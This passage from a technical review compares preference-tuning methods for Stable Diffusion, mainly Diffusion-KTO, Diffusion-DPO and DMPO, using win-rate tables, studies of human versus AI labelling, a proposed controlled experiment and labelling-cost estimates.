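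This comparison is weak evidence that binary labels are better, because Diffusion-KTO's labels came from Pick-a-Pic's pairs, so both methods learned from the same human choices. The methods also have different losses, and the researchers trained Diffusion-KTO themselves but used a released version of Diffusion-DPO. Diffusion-KTO trained mostly on desirable images, while Diffusion-DPO uses equal numbers of winners and losers.

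Another of their experiments shows how much the training method can matter. They added "good image" or "bad image" to each prompt and trained a model on the images with the ordinary denoising loss. Like Diffusion-KTO, this model used preferred and non-preferred images without pairing them, but Diffusion-KTO beat it on PickScore 73.6% of the time, compared with 61.8% against Diffusion-DPO. On the aesthetic predictor, Diffusion-KTO beat it only 50.6% of the time.

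Diffusion-KTO's win rate against Diffusion-DPO varies widely with the automatic score used. It was 78.4% on ImageReward and 74.2% on the aesthetic predictor, but only 53.2% on CLIP and 51.6% on HPSv2. The HPSv2 result may be too low. Li and colleagues report that Diffusion-KTO beat the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 on that score 62.0% of the time, while two later studies found that the released model did so about 85% of the time.

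### Retraining both methods

In one of those later studies, Kang and colleagues tested the released models and also retrained models with both methods on Pick-a-Pic. The table shows how often each model beat the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts. The last column covers ordinary fine-tuning on the winning images alone.

| Score | Released DPO | Released KTO | Retrained DPO | Retrained KTO | Winners only |
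|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 77.8% | 80.8% | 80.4% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| HPSv2 | 69.3% | 85.8% | 72.0% | 83.4% | 84.2% |
| CLIP | 56.9% | 59.8% | 61.0% | 58.5% | 59.3% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 67.0% | 77.0% | 64.4% | 78.7% | 82.4% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 78.9% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| Average | 67.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 76.8% |

Retraining cut Diffusion-KTO's average lead from 9.4 points to 4.8, and Diffusion-DPO scored higher on PickScore and CLIP. The amount of training still differed, with Diffusion-DPO getting 1,000 updates on batches of 2,048 and Diffusion-KTO getting 50,000 updates on batches of 8. If the 2,048 refers to image pairs, as in the original Diffusion-DPO experiments, Diffusion-DPO processed about ten times as many images as Diffusion-KTO.

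Kang and colleagues' own changes to training then reversed the order, and Diffusion-DPO averaged 78.8% to Diffusion-KTO's 75.3%. Which method scores higher therefore depends on training details unrelated to the form of the feedback.

Diffusion-KTO's results resemble those of fine-tuning on winners more than they resemble Diffusion-DPO's. This suggests that much of its advantage comes from imitating good images, which would help Stable Diffusion 1.5 because Pick-a-Pic's images came from better generators. Imitation makes SDXL worse, so Diffusion-KTO might lose its lead there. Kang and colleagues' main SDXL comparison doesn't include Diffusion-KTO.

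They also checked whether the models' implicit rewards were higher for the preferred image in 5,000 human-labelled pairs. This was true for 48.3% of pairs with the released Diffusion-DPO and 50.7% with the released Diffusion-KTO, no better than guessing. Wallace and colleagues had reported 60.8% for their version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the result probably depends on how the researchers measured the reward. Still, a model might be able to make better-scoring images without learning much about which of two images people prefer.

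### A common opponent

*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* compares both released models with a newer method, DMPO. It learns from the same pairs as Diffusion-DPO but with a different loss. With $u$ as the margin inside Diffusion-DPO's loss, DMPO minimises

$$\sigma(u)\log\frac{\sigma(u)}{1-\alpha} + \sigma(-u)\log\frac{\sigma(-u)}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the loss is zero when the model gives the recorded winner a 99% chance of being chosen. Unlike Diffusion-DPO's loss, it rises again if that probability goes above 99%.

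The next table shows how often DMPO beat each opponent on Pick-a-Pic prompts, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the starting model for all of them.

| Score | Against Diffusion-DPO | Against Diffusion-KTO | Against ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 73.4% | 69.0% | 67.2% |
| HPS | 77.2% | 50.8% | 50.6% |
| CLIP | 56.8% | 55.2% | 52.8% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 64.8% | 55.2% | 53.2% |
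| ImageReward | 68.4% | 50.2% | 50.2% |

Diffusion-KTO did better than Diffusion-DPO against this opponent on every score, and ordinary fine-tuning did at least as well as Diffusion-KTO. That fits the idea that imitation explains much of Diffusion-KTO's advantage. DMPO's lead over Diffusion-KTO shows that a method with a suitable loss can do well with pairwise data.

People in the study also compared DMPO's images with those from five alternatives, including the original model, on 100 prompts. Two or three people judged each pair of images, for a total of 1,500 judgments. They rated general preference, visual appeal and prompt alignment separately, and DMPO was preferred to every alternative on all three.

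The study didn't compare Diffusion-KTO and Diffusion-DPO directly, and an indirect comparison needs more data. With about 300 judgments per opponent, their results against DMPO would have to differ by roughly 8 percentage points to rule out chance.

### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

Wallace and colleagues compared human and AI labels on the same Pick-a-Pic image pairs, using Diffusion-DPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each set. The AI labels came from PickScore. On PartiPrompts, human judges preferred the model trained on PickScore labels to the original 63.3% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the model trained on human labels.

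If both figures cover all 1,632 prompts, the difference is barely large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The difference also doesn't show that AI judgment is better than human judgment, because PickScore was trained on human choices from the first release of Pick-a-Pic. Wallace and colleagues describe the relabelling as data cleaning. It replaces one user's choice with a prediction based on thousands of choices, which removes some mistakes and some individual taste.

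The researchers also relabelled the pairs with HPSv2, CLIP and the aesthetic predictor. Training on labels from PickScore or HPSv2 improved automatic scores for both appearance and prompt alignment. Training on the aesthetic predictor's labels improved the appearance scores but lowered the CLIP score. The images and loss were the same, so these differences must come mainly from the models that labelled the pairs.

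Zhang and colleagues compared Adaptive-DPO with a voting method that combines the human label with four automatic scores. The voting method also did better than the human labels alone. This supports cleaning the labels, but an automatic score may favour labels that other automatic scores helped to choose.

Karthik and colleagues found a larger advantage for AI labels, but they also changed the images. SDXL scored 76.74 on DSG after Diffusion-DPO training on Pick-a-Pic's human choices and 78.04 after training on Syn-Pic with labels from HPSv2.1. Training on the Syn-Pic images with random labels still improved on the original SDXL, by about half as much as training on Pick-a-Pic with human labels. They take this comparison as evidence that image quality matters.

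### An experiment that would isolate the signal

To find out which form of feedback teaches a generator most, researchers would need to change the question and keep everything else the same. One possible design has five steps:

1. One generator makes four images for each of several thousand prompts, so that it can't improve just by imitating a stronger model.
2. Raters from one pool judge whether each image is acceptable, choose the better of two, or rank all four. They use the same written criteria, no rater sees the same images twice, and each question gets the same amount of paid time.
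3. A VLM answers the same questions about the same images.
4. Reward models of identical design learn from each set of answers. For verdicts, the probability of "acceptable" is $\sigma(r-b)$, where $b$ is the rater's threshold. Choices use the Bradley–Terry model and rankings the Plackett–Luce model.
5. Each reward model relabels one fixed set of pairs, and Diffusion-DPO trains a copy of the generator on them.

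This keeps the generator's loss the same, but the last step discards the absolute standard that verdicts provide. The researchers should also turn the verdicts into pairs and the choices into binary labels, then train with both Diffusion-KTO and Diffusion-DPO on each set. If Diffusion-KTO does better on both sets, the loss is probably responsible. If real verdicts work better with both losses, the form of the feedback matters.

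New raters would then compare the generators on new prompts. They should also say whether each image is acceptable, since a test based only on comparisons could favour models trained on comparisons. If raters truly prefer one generator 55% of the time, about 780 independent votes would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

At the prices used above, the main experiment would cost roughly $10,300 before the extra runs and the VLM's fees, about a fifth of the estimate for Pick-a-Pic. Human labels would cost $7,500, or $2,500 of paid time for each of the three questions. Training six generators three times each would add about $2,200 if each run took as long as RankDPO's, and comparing all 15 pairs of generators would add about $600.

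### Cost, error and what the generator learns

Until someone runs such an experiment, any comparison has to combine results from different studies. The table uses the price estimates above, and the GPT-4o figures cover only image processing.

| Form and judge | Cost | Typical error | What it can teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict by a person | One image per label; likes are free to collect but need cleaning | Raters differ in strictness | Which images are acceptable, without degrees of quality |
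| Verdict by a VLM | About 0.2 cents per image with GPT-4o | Overlooks faults the questions don't cover | Whether an image meets written requirements |
| Choice by a person | About 5 cents | Close calls, slips and winners that are still poor | Which image people prefer, without the reason |
| Choice by a VLM | About 0.8 cents with GPT-4o, judging both orders | Favours an image because of its position | The judge's preferences, including its biases |
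| Ranking by a person | More time than one choice, but less per implied pair if done efficiently | Unreliable order in the middle | Which images in a group are best and worst |
| Ranking by five reward models | Under 0.01 cents per image | Biases that the models share | An average of earlier human preferences |
| Marked-up image by a person | Clicks, marked words and several scores for each image | Missing objects are hard to mark | Where a fault is and which words it concerns |
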